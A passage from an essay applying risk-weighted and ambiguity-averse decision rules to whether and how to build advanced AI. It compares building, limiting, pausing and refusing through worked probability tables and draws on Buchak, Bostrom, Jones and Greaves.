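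The same sum explains why a risk-averse person always counts a wider spread around the same average against an option. Suppose a prospect gives a 40 percent chance of a utility of 100, a 30 percent chance of 50 and a 30 percent chance of 0. Moving one percentage point of probability from 50 to 0 and another from 50 to 100 leaves the average unchanged. The chance of getting at least 50 falls from 70 to 69 percent, and the chance of getting 100 rises from 40 to 41 percent. With r(x) = x², the first change lowers the prospect's value by 50 × (0.70² − 0.69²) = 0.70, and the second raises it by 50 × (0.41² − 0.40²) = 0.41.

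The verdict would be the same with other numbers. The lower steps are always at least as likely as the higher ones, and a convex risk function is steeper where the chances are higher, so taking a point from the lower steps lowers the total more than adding a point to the higher ones raises it. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) gives a theorem by Chew, Karni and Safra on gambles for money. It says that a person who weights outcomes by rank dislikes every such spread exactly when extra money brings them less and less utility and their weighting of probabilities is convex. Convex weighting is enough by itself in a related theory by Yaari, which takes the money at face value, and it is enough here too because the outcomes are already utilities.

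Building advanced AI may not have a wider spread of possible outcomes than not building it, and the average outcomes may not be close, although people who call AI a gamble often assume both.

### Case A: building is the bolder option

In both of two invented cases, a miserable future has a utility of −100 and extinction has a utility of 0. In case A, building AI is likely to lead to a wonderful future but also brings considerable danger. Without AI, humanity will probably muddle along tolerably.

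| Case A | Good future | Extinction | Miserable future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 70% (utility 100) | 25% | 5% |
| Not building | 90% (utility 30) | 8% | 2% |

Building has an expected utility of 65, compared with 25 for not building, so a risk-neutral person builds, even though building more than doubles the chance of misery and more than triples the chance of extinction. The next table shows how much each step contributes to the difference between the two options, with a plus sign where building does better.

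| Steps of utility | Chance if building | Chance if not building | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 to 0 | 95% | 98% | −3.0 | −5.8 | −10.8 |
| 0 to 30 | 70% | 90% | −6.0 | −9.6 | −12.5 |
| 30 to 100 | 70% | 0% | +49.0 | +34.3 | +16.8 |
| Total | | | +40.0 | +18.9 | −6.5 |

As k rises from 1 to 4, building's disadvantage on the lower steps grows from 9 points to about 23, and its advantage on the top steps shrinks from 49 points to about 17. Not building becomes the better choice once k passes about 3.35. Someone with a k of 3.35 would accept about 10 bird species for certain in place of an even chance of 100. Most people who call themselves careful are probably less averse to risk than that, so on these numbers they should favor building advanced AI.

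### Case B: not building is the bolder option

In case B, a world without AI usually turns out very well but has a large chance of ending in lasting misery. Someone might believe this if they count animal suffering heavily, or if they expect a tyranny that only AI-enforced institutions could prevent. Building AI makes lasting misery very unlikely, but the good future it brings is less good than the one without AI, perhaps because people lose some of their influence over the future.

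| Case B | Good future | Extinction | Miserable future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 85% (utility 50) | 14% | 1% |
| Not building | 82% (utility 70) | 3% | 15% |

Risk-neutral people narrowly prefer not to build, by 42.4 to 41.5. Building becomes the better choice with only slight risk aversion, once k passes about 1.05. At that level, Sheila would still need 48 species for certain to give up an even chance of 100. At k = 2, building is worth about 34 and not building about 19. Building gains almost 26 points on the steps from −100 to 0, because its chance of reaching 0 or better is 99 percent, compared with 85 percent for not building. It loses only about 13 points on the steps above 50, which it can't reach.

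Building also makes extinction almost five times as likely in this case. At k = 2, a risk-averse person who counts the miserable future still clearly prefers building, though someone who thought only about extinction would call it reckless.

Here are the values of all four prospects:

| k | A: building | A: not building | B: building | B: not building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 25.0 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
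| 2 | 39.3 | 20.3 | 34.1 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 22.2 | −16.2 |
| 10 | −37.3 | −7.8 | 0.3 | −70.7 |

Greater caution makes a person less inclined to build AI in case A and more inclined in case B. Two people with the same values and the same risk function may therefore disagree about building it, because they hold different beliefs about what AI will do. There is little evidence about which beliefs are right. It favours case A in one respect, since AI seems more likely to add to the danger of lasting misery than to remove it, but nobody knows whether the good future is 70 percent likely or 30.

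### What moderate caution depends on

The chance of success has a large effect on case A. The table shows how the critical value of k changes with the probability that building leads to a good future or to misery, with extinction making up the rest. The odds for not building stay the same.

| Good future if building | Misery if building | k above which not building wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.7 |
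| 70% | 5% | 3.35 |
| 85% | 5% | 7.1 |
| 70% | 2% | 4.8 |
| 70% | 10% | 2.5 |

A person with k = 2 would build if the good future were 70 percent likely and refuse if it were 50 percent likely. The same person would still build if the chance of misery doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

At k = 2 in case A, a percentage point of misery still counts for more than a point of success. Moving one point from extinction to misery loses about 1.9, and moving one from extinction to the good future gains about 1.4. But reasonable people disagree by tens of points about whether advanced AI would go well, and most of them probably disagree by only a few points about whether it would lead to a future worse than extinction. Moderately cautious people should therefore expect their verdict to depend mainly on the chance of success, unless, as in case B, they think one option is far more likely to lead to misery.

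Building AI also makes sense only if success would be better than what would happen otherwise. If the good future without AI were worth 80 in case A instead of 30, not building would have an expected utility of 70 and would beat building at every level of caution k ≥ 1. Someone who is content with how the world is going would therefore need to fear catastrophe much less to reject building AI.

### What extreme caution depends on

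As k grows, almost all the weight goes to the worst outcome. If both options have the same worst outcome, the one less likely to lead to it is eventually preferred. In case A, building avoids misery with a probability of 0.95 and not building with a probability of 0.98. The ratio 0.98^k / 0.95^k grows without limit as k rises, and gains from better outcomes can't make up for this because 0.70^k and 0.90^k shrink even faster, so not building is eventually preferred. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, can't separate the two options, since both could end at −100, but the risk-weighted rule still can, however high k gets.

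As k rises, the option whose worst outcome is worse eventually ranks lower, however improbable that outcome is, but k may have to be very large. Suppose building has a one in a million chance of a utility of −1,000 and otherwise gives 0, while not building has a 10 percent chance of −100 and otherwise gives 0. Not building ranks higher only once k passes about 105,000.

Even a difference of a few percentage points may matter only to people with attitudes to risk that hardly anyone has. If building's chance of a good future in case A rose to 90 percent because extinction became less likely, and its chance of misery stayed at 5 percent, not building would win only when k exceeds about 10.7. At that level, Sheila would give up an 80 percent chance of 100 species for 9 certain ones.

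A person who becomes steadily more cautious can change sides twice, because moderate and extreme caution depend on different probabilities. Suppose building gives a 35 percent chance of a good future worth 100, a 64 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of misery. Not building gives a 90 percent chance of a future worth 30, a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 5 percent chance of misery. Building has the higher expected utility, 34 against 22. Once k passes about 1.6, the person prefers not building, because it is much more likely to lead to a tolerable future. Above about 4.9, they prefer building again, because it is less likely to end in misery. By then they value both prospects at slightly less than extinction.

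Even when the odds are fixed, whether a cautious person would build advanced AI or refuse depends on how cautious they are.

### Why welcoming extinction is no reason to build AI

For sufficiently risk-averse people, preventing extinction is not worthwhile. Even they should not welcome a technology that could kill everyone unless it also reduces the chance of misery.

Take someone with k = 2 who thinks that, without AI, humanity has a 20 percent chance of a good future worth 100, a 70 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a miserable future worth −100. The value of this prospect is 4 − 19 = −15, so this person would rather humanity ended now. AI might change the odds in several ways:

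| | Good future | Extinction | Misery | Value at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 70% | 10% | −15.0 |
| AI halves the chance of every surviving future | 10% | 85% | 5% | −8.8 |
| AI replaces some good futures with extinction | 10% | 80% | 10% | −18.0 |
| AI replaces some good futures with extinction and some with misery | 10% | 77% | 13% | −23.3 |

Every kind of AI in the table makes extinction more likely, but only the first makes the future look better to this pessimist. Pettigrew's argument relies on the assumption that the added probability of extinction comes from both miserable and happy futures, in proportion to their present chances. That would hold for an AI that killed people regardless of how their future would have gone, but not for one that turned promising futures into extinction and left the tyrannies in place.

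An AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also create misery of its own. In the favourable row, shifting only a little over three percentage points of probability from extinction to lasting misery would cancel the benefit.

If AI makes both extinction and misery more likely, as in the last row, the comparison doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Without AI, the chance of avoiding misery is 90 percent rather than 87, and the chance of a good future is 20 percent rather than 10. Not building gives a higher chance of reaching each utility level above the lowest, so it is the better choice for anyone who prefers better outcomes to worse ones, whether or not they want humanity to survive.

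A person can consistently think that preventing extinction in general does more harm than good and still campaign against AI. A donation to the Happy Future Fund shifts probability from extinction to all the surviving futures, including the miserable one, but if AI is a cause of both extinction and misery, not building it removes a cause of both.

### Choosing what to guard against

If someone builds advanced AI anyway, people who work on its safety have to choose which dangers to focus on. Work on keeping AI under control mostly shifts probability from extinction to survival, while work on preventing AI-enforced tyranny, the mistreatment of digital minds or threats between AI systems mostly reduces the chance of misery.

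To compare the two kinds of work, suppose the good future has a probability g, the miserable future has a probability s, and misery is b times as bad as the good future is good. Moving a small amount of probability from misery to extinction raises the chance of avoiding misery, which is 1 − s. Its value is proportional to b × k × (1 − s)^(k−1). Moving the same amount from extinction to the good future raises g, and its value is proportional to k × g^(k−1). Dividing one by the other gives the exchange rate between them:

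b × ((1 − s) / g)^(k−1).

For a risk-neutral person, k is 1 and the exchange rate is simply b. For a risk-averse person it is higher, and it rises as the good future becomes less likely. With b = 1, it takes these values:

| Good future / extinction / misery | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 19% / 1% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 50% / 45% / 5% | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 10% / 85% / 5% | 1 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 90 |

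At k = 2 on the middle odds, shifting one percentage point of probability from misery to extinction is worth as much as shifting 1.9 points from extinction to a good future. On the bleak odds, it is worth as much as shifting 9.5 points.

An optimist and a pessimist with the same risk function should therefore set different priorities. Risk aversion alone gives the optimist in the top row little reason to prioritize preventing misery. For the exchange rate to reach 10, k would have to be nearly 12 in the top row but only about 2 in the bottom row. An optimist who wants to concentrate on preventing misery needs another reason, such as the belief that the worst futures are ten times as bad as the good ones are good (b = 10). This is a claim about value, and it raises the exchange rate by the same factor whatever the odds.

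Moving probability from misery directly to a good future is worth the exchange rate plus 1, because it is the same as moving it to extinction and then to the good future. On the middle odds at k = 2, this is 2.9. So a project that helps free institutions survive the arrival of AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as one that only ensures a would-be tyranny ends in extinction.

Control over AI could also help a tyrant. Suppose better control methods prevent extinction, but only some of the saved worlds become good and the rest fall under a lasting tyranny. Developing these methods is worthwhile only if the odds that a saved world becomes good are higher than the exchange rate. At k = 2, at least 55 percent of the saved worlds must become good on the hopeful odds, 66 percent on the middle odds and 90 percent on the bleak ones. If the saved worlds divide in the same proportion as the surviving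 futures already do, this test is the same as the threshold for extinction prevention.

A safety researcher who fears that bad rulers will misuse a controllable AI doesn't have to abandon control research. On optimistic odds, bad rulers would have to misuse the AI in almost half the worlds that the research saves before it did net harm. A pessimist has a much smaller margin and so has more reason to ask who will control the AI.

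The exchange rate applies only to small changes. On the hopeful odds, the chance of misery is 1 percent, so removing it entirely would add only about 2 points at k = 2. Turning the 19 percent chance of extinction into a good future would add 34. A single donor or a small research group can use the exchange rate, but a government that could greatly reduce either danger should compare these total gains.

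The exchange rate also doesn't measure how much probability a given amount of work can move. On the middle odds, at k = 2, work against misery is better if an hour of it moves more than about 53 percent as much probability as an hour of work against extinction. Nobody has measured how much either kind of work moves. Work against misery may be more productive because fewer people do it, or less productive because the dangers are more distant and harder to test. In Pettigrew's model, the happy future has a chance of only 1 in 100,000, and the exchange rate at k = 2 is about 100,000. Work against misery would then be better even if it moved only a small fraction as much probability as work that turned extinction into a happy future.

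### Building a limited AI

Besides building advanced AI at once or never building it, people could build less powerful systems or build it later. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

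OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit gives up some of the best outcomes to make the worst ones less likely. Suppose that in case A it lowers the utility of the good future from 100 to 60, but raises the chance of that future from 70 to 85 percent and cuts the chance of misery from 5 to 2 percent.

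| k | Building without a limit | Building with a limit | Not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |

A risk-neutral person rejects the limit because it loses 16 points on average. Someone with k = 2 is almost indifferent, and anyone more cautious accepts it. People also prefer the limit to never building until k reaches about 12. On these numbers, nearly everyone who would otherwise refuse AI because of its risks would accept it with the limit. This assumes that the limit works, and a government or company that secretly broke it would have a more powerful system than those that complied.

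According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it would rather go without superintelligence permanently than lose human control of the future by building it. Most people would probably rank these two outcomes the same way, but the ranking doesn't settle what to do when keeping control is likely but uncertain. One company could sincerely hold this preference and still build with a 10 percent chance of losing control, while another with the same preference refused at 1 percent.

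### Building later

Delaying advanced AI gives researchers time to make it safer. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that an international agreement to postpone AGI could give humanity more time to deliberate before making irreversible decisions. Delay also has drawbacks. Other catastrophes could happen in the meantime, people alive now might die before AI could help them (which is important in Bostrom's models), or someone less careful could build AI first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives this last danger as a reason against a full pause. Common Dreams quotes him as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

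Amodei's worry fits easily into case A. Suppose that careful builders who wait get an 85 percent chance of a good future, a 13 percent chance of extinction and a 2 percent chance of misery. If a reckless rival builds first, the chances are 50, 35 and 15 percent. Waiting is better than building at once if the rival is unlikely enough to get there first:

| Attitude to risk | Highest chance of a reckless rival at which waiting is better |
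|---|---|
| k = 1 | 37.5% |
| k = 2 | 36% |
| k = 4 | 34% |
| k = 10 | 27% |
| Limit as k grows | 23% |

Very cautious people tolerate a smaller chance of a rival because a rival would make misery more likely. But the differences are small, and they hardly matter between k = 1 and k = 4. People who disagree about this kind of delay mostly disagree about how likely a rival is and how much the extra time would improve safety, which arguments about risk aversion can't settle.

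An enforceable agreement among all the leading countries would greatly reduce the danger from rivals. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan by more than two dozen researchers to stop the training of new models for perhaps ten years. Under the plan, manufacturers would make only "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. According to the same article, the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

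A pause might also never end. Suppose no rival is a threat, but there is an even chance that a pause becomes permanent. If the pause ends, the world gets the careful builders' odds, worth about 68 at k = 2. If it doesn't, the world gets the prospect of not building, worth about 20. The risk-weighted rule combines the probabilities from the two cases before valuing them, which gives a 42.5 percent chance of the best future, a 45 percent chance of the tolerable one, a 10.5 percent chance of extinction and a 2 percent chance of misery. This combined prospect is worth about 32, less than the 39 that building at once is worth, so the person builds at once. Averaging the two values instead would give 44 and favor the pause.

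The value drops because the chance of the best future halves, from 85 to 42.5 percent, so its weight falls to a quarter of what it was. With a convex risk function, an uncertain mixture of two prospects is never worth more than the average of their values. The same effect made waiting unattractive in Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's two-planet case. Here it gives a risk-averse person a reason to care about how a pause ends.

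Whether a pause will end is less doubtful if its length is fixed than if its end depends on a judgement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports developing it. Scientists may never agree on this, and a government could always deny that they had. On the numbers above, a risk-neutral person would need about a 69 percent chance that the pause will end to prefer it to building at once. Someone with k = 2 would need about 64 percent, and someone with k = 3 about 52 percent. Above k = 3.35, even a permanent ban is better than building at once, though a pause that reliably ended in safer AI would be better still.

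## Diminishing returns, ambiguity and worst-case rules

In the comparisons so far, risk aversion meant giving extra weight to outcomes that rank low among the possible ones. Economists usually use the term for a dislike of gambles that arises because each extra dollar or year of life benefits a person less than the one before. Other people dislike gambles with unknown odds, judge options only by their worst case, or hate the thought that their own efforts might achieve nothing. All of these people might call themselves risk-averse, and they can disagree about whether to build advanced AI.

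### Growth against extinction

Economists often model diminishing returns with constant relative risk aversion. The utility of consuming an amount c is then

c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

or the logarithm of c if γ is 1. The number γ (gamma), which economists also call the curvature, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half at γ = 1, a quarter at γ = 2 and an eighth at γ = 3. The word "constant" means that rich and poor people with the same γ would give up the same share of their wealth to avoid a gamble over a given share of it.

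When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much utility a person can gain from higher consumption. At γ = 2, doubling consumption provides half the gain that unlimited consumption would, so even explosive economic growth can't justify much risk.

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. The results depend heavily on γ. In a later presentation, Jones (2025) describes a thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year if nothing goes wrong, but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. With γ = 1, a planner would accept up to a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2 or 3, the limit falls to 2 percent or less.

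In one version of the model, the planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth and carries the same risk of extinction every year. Suppose that consumption rises by 10 percent a year while the AI runs, that the yearly risk is 1 percent, and that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. The planner can switch the AI off at any time and keep the gains, and maximises the chance of survival times the utility of the consumption reached. The best choices are then as follows:

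| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

At γ = 2 or 3, people soon have most of what they want, and staying alive to enjoy it matters more than becoming richer. But these limits are far above the 1 in 36,000 risk that the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* accepted at γ = 1.5. The answer therefore also depends on what a model assumes about growth, discounting and how bad extinction is.

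The limit on acceptable risk rises again if AI also makes people live longer. Jones finds that people with γ of 2 or more are very reluctant to risk extinction for higher consumption. But if AI halved death rates, his planner would accept an extinction risk of about 25 percent even at γ = 3. Extra years at a high standard of living don't lose their value the way extra purchases do, and a person who would otherwise die of cancer has less to lose from a technology that might kill them.

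Instead of refusing AI, a cautious society could spend more on making it safe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from estimates of how much people value their own safety, which imply that the average person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. If the danger from AI falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent is justified even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, 1 percent is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2026), which quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

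### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom applies diminishing returns to years of life. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

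Waiting to launch can still make sense if safety research lowers the risk. In the simplest version, some people die of ordinary causes during the wait, but the rest have a better chance of surviving the launch. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, life expectancy is highest if they launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50 percent.

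Bostrom then gives less value to the later years of a long life, using γ = 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value their own years of life. The best launch dates become somewhat later, and the risk at launch falls, but not dramatically. He argues that even substantial risk aversion does not change the overall picture.

It is doubtful that 0.26 is substantial. Bostrom says that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. A person with γ = 0.26 would refuse that bet, but would accept it if the chance of success were 60 percent. The table lists several minimum chances of success that a person might require, the curvature each implies, and the highest risk of extinction that person would accept to live 1,400 years instead of 40. It leaves out time discounting and changes in the quality of life.

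| Chance of success needed to gamble for a doubled lifespan | γ | Highest risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97% |
| 60% | 0.26 | 93% |
| 80% | 0.68 | 68% |
| 90% | 0.85 | 42% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 5% |

Someone who would gamble with their life only at odds of 99 to 1 therefore accepts a 5 percent risk from AI. Many ordinary people are probably closer to this row than to the second one. When γ is 1 or more, this formula gives immediate death a utility of minus infinity, so no risk is acceptable. Jones's planner could accept some risk at γ = 2 because γ in that model applies to consumption, and death lowers utility by only a finite amount.

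The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks hardly anyone would accept a 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is his guess, not a survey result, but the table shows how much depends on it. He also objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now, measures their well-being while mostly ignoring what else they care about, and never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom treat a reckless recommendation as the mere result of a calculation.

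Bostrom does state the restriction, and warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and an attempt to delay it could backfire. One of his examples is that governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce a pause, and so move the world towards totalitarianism. This risk matters especially to people who fear futures worse than extinction.

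The model also gives positive weights to the quality of life before and after superintelligence, so people end up either dead or living lives worth having. Bostrom suggests that an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence might be tolerable, plausibly up to 100 percent, because such a system might not kill everyone. But an AI with nearly right goals could keep some of the survivors alive in misery. He also sets aside digital minds with moral status, which leaves out the clearest way AI could make the future worse than extinction.

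Adding one miserable outcome shows how much this matters. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and in some of the futures where people survive, they live 1,400 miserable years.

| How bad a miserable year is, compared with how good a normal year is | Highest acceptable chance of misery at k = 1 | At k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 39% | 19% |
| Ten times as bad | 7% | 3% |

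Bostrom's conclusion can still hold if there is a small chance of miserable lives, provided misery is only as bad as ordinary life is good. If misery is much worse than that, a chance of a few percent is enough to reverse the conclusion.

### When the total can be negative

The formula for constant relative risk aversion works only for positive amounts. Jones's version can still describe a life worse than death because it adds a constant for the value of being alive. In the example above, at γ = 2, life would stop being worth living if consumption fell below a seventh of its present level. But AI in that example makes people either richer or dead, so nobody's consumption falls that low. Nor does any amount of consumption represent torture.

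To apply diminishing returns to the value of a whole future, which may be negative, we need another curve. A common choice, which Bostrom uses for a robustness check, is

(1 − e^(−κV)) / κ,

where V is the value and κ (kappa) sets the curvature. Extinction keeps a utility of 0. If a good future has a value of V and a miserable one −V, the miserable future now counts e^(κV) times as heavily as the good one. With values of 100 and −100, a κ of 0.01 makes misery count 2.7 times as heavily, and a κ of 0.02 makes it count 7.4 times as heavily.

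In case A, where building AI was the bolder option, a person with this attitude builds if misery counts less than about 7.6 times as heavily, and refuses if it counts more. In case B, where a world without AI had a 15 percent chance of lasting misery, even the slightest curvature favours building. Buchak's risk-weighted rule points the same way in both cases.

People with these two attitudes respond differently when the stakes grow. If both the good and the miserable future become twice as large, a person who uses Buchak's rule makes the same choices as before. For a person with diminishing returns in total value, misery that counted 7.6 times as heavily now counts about 58 times as heavily. Advanced AI could enlarge the future in this way, by letting people settle other stars or run enormous numbers of digital minds. The person with diminishing returns would be more afraid of AI that leads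 to a galactic civilisation than of AI that leaves humanity on Earth, even if the odds of good and bad results were the same.

With the values longtermists discuss, the effect becomes extreme. In Pettigrew's example, the best future is a hundred million times as valuable as the middling one, and the worst is as bad as the best is good. A κ large enough to affect anyone's judgement of middling futures would make even a tiny chance of the worst future outweigh everything else. A person who wants to be cautious without letting tiny chances of misery decide every question needs a different attitude, or a much smaller κ.

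### When nobody knows the odds

So far, every example has given exact probabilities, though nobody knows them for AI. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes how many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, since both bets have the same prize and the same stake.

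One rule that Buchak discusses starts from all the sets of odds that a person takes seriously. The person calculates an option's expected utility on each of them, then averages only the lowest and the highest results:

value = α × highest expected utility + (1 − α) × lowest expected utility.

An α below one half describes ambiguity aversion, and an α of 0 means that only the most pessimistic odds matter. If one forecast gives the day at the beach an expected utility of 3.3 and another gives it 4.7, a person with α = 0.25 values the day at 0.25 × 4.7 + 0.75 × 3.3 = 3.65.

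Suppose that experts disagree about AI, with utilities as in case A:

| | Good future | Extinction | Misery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, pessimistic odds | 20% (utility 100) | 65% | 15% | 5 |
| Building, optimistic odds | 90% (utility 100) | 9% | 1% | 89 |
| Not building, known odds | 90% (utility 30) | 8% | 2% | 25 |

A person who weighs the two forecasts equally values building at 47 and builds. An ambiguity-averse person refuses if α is below about 0.24. If this person also applies Buchak's risk-weighted rule with k = 2 to each set of odds, they refuse if α is below about 0.43, so a much milder aversion to ambiguity is enough.

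Ambiguity about the odds without AI could reverse this. Suppose the pessimistic forecast for a world without AI is a 60 percent chance of the tolerable future, 15 percent of extinction and 25 percent of misery, and the optimistic forecast is 95, 4 and 1 percent. The expected utility of not building then ranges from −7 to 27.5. Both ends of this range are lower than the corresponding ends for building, so the rule favors building at every α.

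Whether the odds are vaguer with AI or without it depends partly on the time horizon. For the next few decades, they are vaguer with AI. Historians have studied many wars and dictatorships, but there has been no superintelligence to study, and researchers still can't tell whether a computer could suffer. Over thousands or millions of years, the odds without AI are vague too, because a few centuries of history are weak evidence about such a long period. Greaves and colleagues point out that the risk of premature extinction is already extremely ambiguous. Deciding not to build AI now also leaves it uncertain who might build it later.

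For a strongly ambiguity-averse person, though, the width of the range of forecasts matters less than its lower end. A technology that might be wonderful or merely good also has vague odds, but nobody has reason to fear it. The disagreement is about whether the worst credible forecast is worse with AI than without it. Someone who takes permanent AI-enforced tyranny and mass digital suffering seriously will probably think it is, while someone who thinks a world without AI already contains vast animal suffering with no prospect of ending may think it isn't.

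Tests can make the odds clearer before anyone has to decide. In one of Bostrom's models, the chance that a newly built system causes a catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. Their best policy is to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, and in most cases they expect a short delay. Treating the seven values as equally likely makes the developers neutral about ambiguity. If they acted on the pessimistic odds instead, they would want better tests or a longer wait, because the tests in the model can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

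Ambiguity also affects people who work on AI safety. In the earlier example, Buchak's existential insurance and her steady programme each raised expected utility by 1, and the risk-averse donor chose the insurance. Suppose nobody knows whether the insurance lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point or by one and a half. At α = 0.25, the insurance is worth only 0.75 to an ambiguity-averse, risk-neutral donor, who therefore prefers the steady programme. If the donor is also risk-averse, with k = 2, the insurance is worth about 1.43, so the donor still chooses it.

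### The worst case

Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it needs no probabilities at all. It seems suited to a question on which nobody agrees about the odds. But its verdict on AI depends entirely on which outcomes a person counts as possible. With extinction at 0 and a tolerable future at 30, several beliefs lead to different choices:

| What the person counts as possible | Worst outcome if building | Worst outcome if not building | Choice under maximin |
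|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI could end humanity | 0 | 30 | Not building |
| Other disasters could also end humanity | 0 | 0 | None |
| AI could cause lasting misery, and nothing else could | −100 | 0 | Not building |
| Lasting misery is possible with or without AI | −100 | −100 | None |
| Digital minds could suffer on a far larger scale | −1,000 | −100 | Not building |
| Only AI could ever end a far larger misery | −100 | −1,000 | Building |

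Under a worst-case rule, a one in a trillion chance of lasting misery without AI is enough to turn a firm refusal to build it into a tie. Another scenario with even worse suffering, however unlikely, can then break the tie in either direction. Avoiding this requires ignoring possibilities below some probability, which makes the result depend on probabilities after all, and on an arbitrary cutoff.

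Comparing the next-worst outcomes doesn't help much, because in case A both options can end in misery and both can end in extinction. That leaves only the best outcomes to compare, and building has the better one (100 against 30). So someone who is extremely cautious in this way would build, even though building is more likely to lead to misery and to extinction. An extremely cautious person who used Buchak's rule would not build.

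The ambiguity rule with α = 0 resembles maximin, but it compares the options' lowest expected utilities instead of their worst outcomes. Those expected utilities differ if misery is more likely on one option's pessimistic forecast than on the other's, so the rule usually favors one of them. This makes it more useful than maximin for someone who distrusts all forecasts but still wants to compare building with not building.

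### Fear of making no difference

All these people care about how the future turns out, but others care about how much they themselves change it. Greaves and colleagues call caution about one's own effect difference-making risk aversion, and it can lead to quite different choices.

They imagine Evie, who has $1,000 to give and thinks that preventing human extinction is extraordinarily valuable. Her donation has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing it. If she maximised expected value, she would give to that cause. She prefers a health charity because she considers extinction work too risky, by which she means that her own money might achieve nothing. If she were instead averse to risks to the world, she might have a stronger reason to reduce the chance of catastrophe, or a weaker one on some assumptions, such as Pettigrew's.

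Wanting to be sure of making a difference can lead people to choose what is plainly worse for the world. In an example by Greaves and colleagues, without any action, the world is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One option adds 10 either way, so the world is worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails. The other adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails. Both options give an even chance of 10, but the second gives slightly more than 20 otherwise, where the first gives 20, so the second is better for the world. A person who wants to be sure of making a difference still prefers the first, because it adds value however the coin lands.

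AI could present a similar choice on a larger scale. Suppose that without AI, free institutions have an even chance of surviving. If they survive, the future is worth 100, and if they fail, the result is lasting misery, worth −100. An AI-enforced order would raise the future to 110 if the institutions would have failed, but lower it to −90 if they would have survived. The good and bad outcomes are then each 10 points better than without AI, and just as likely, so anyone who cares about the state of the world should accept the AI-enforced order, at any k. But the person who introduces it changes the future by either +210 or −190. If this person applies Buchak's rule with k = 2 to the change instead of to the world, the change is worth −90, and they refuse.

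Some people will think the refusal is right because they would be responsible for ruining a world that was going to be fine. That is a moral objection to doing harm, and Greaves and colleagues leave open whether such considerations matter. They argue only that these preferences don't express pure concern for the good of the world, and suggest that the preferences may reflect a wish for a meaningful life.

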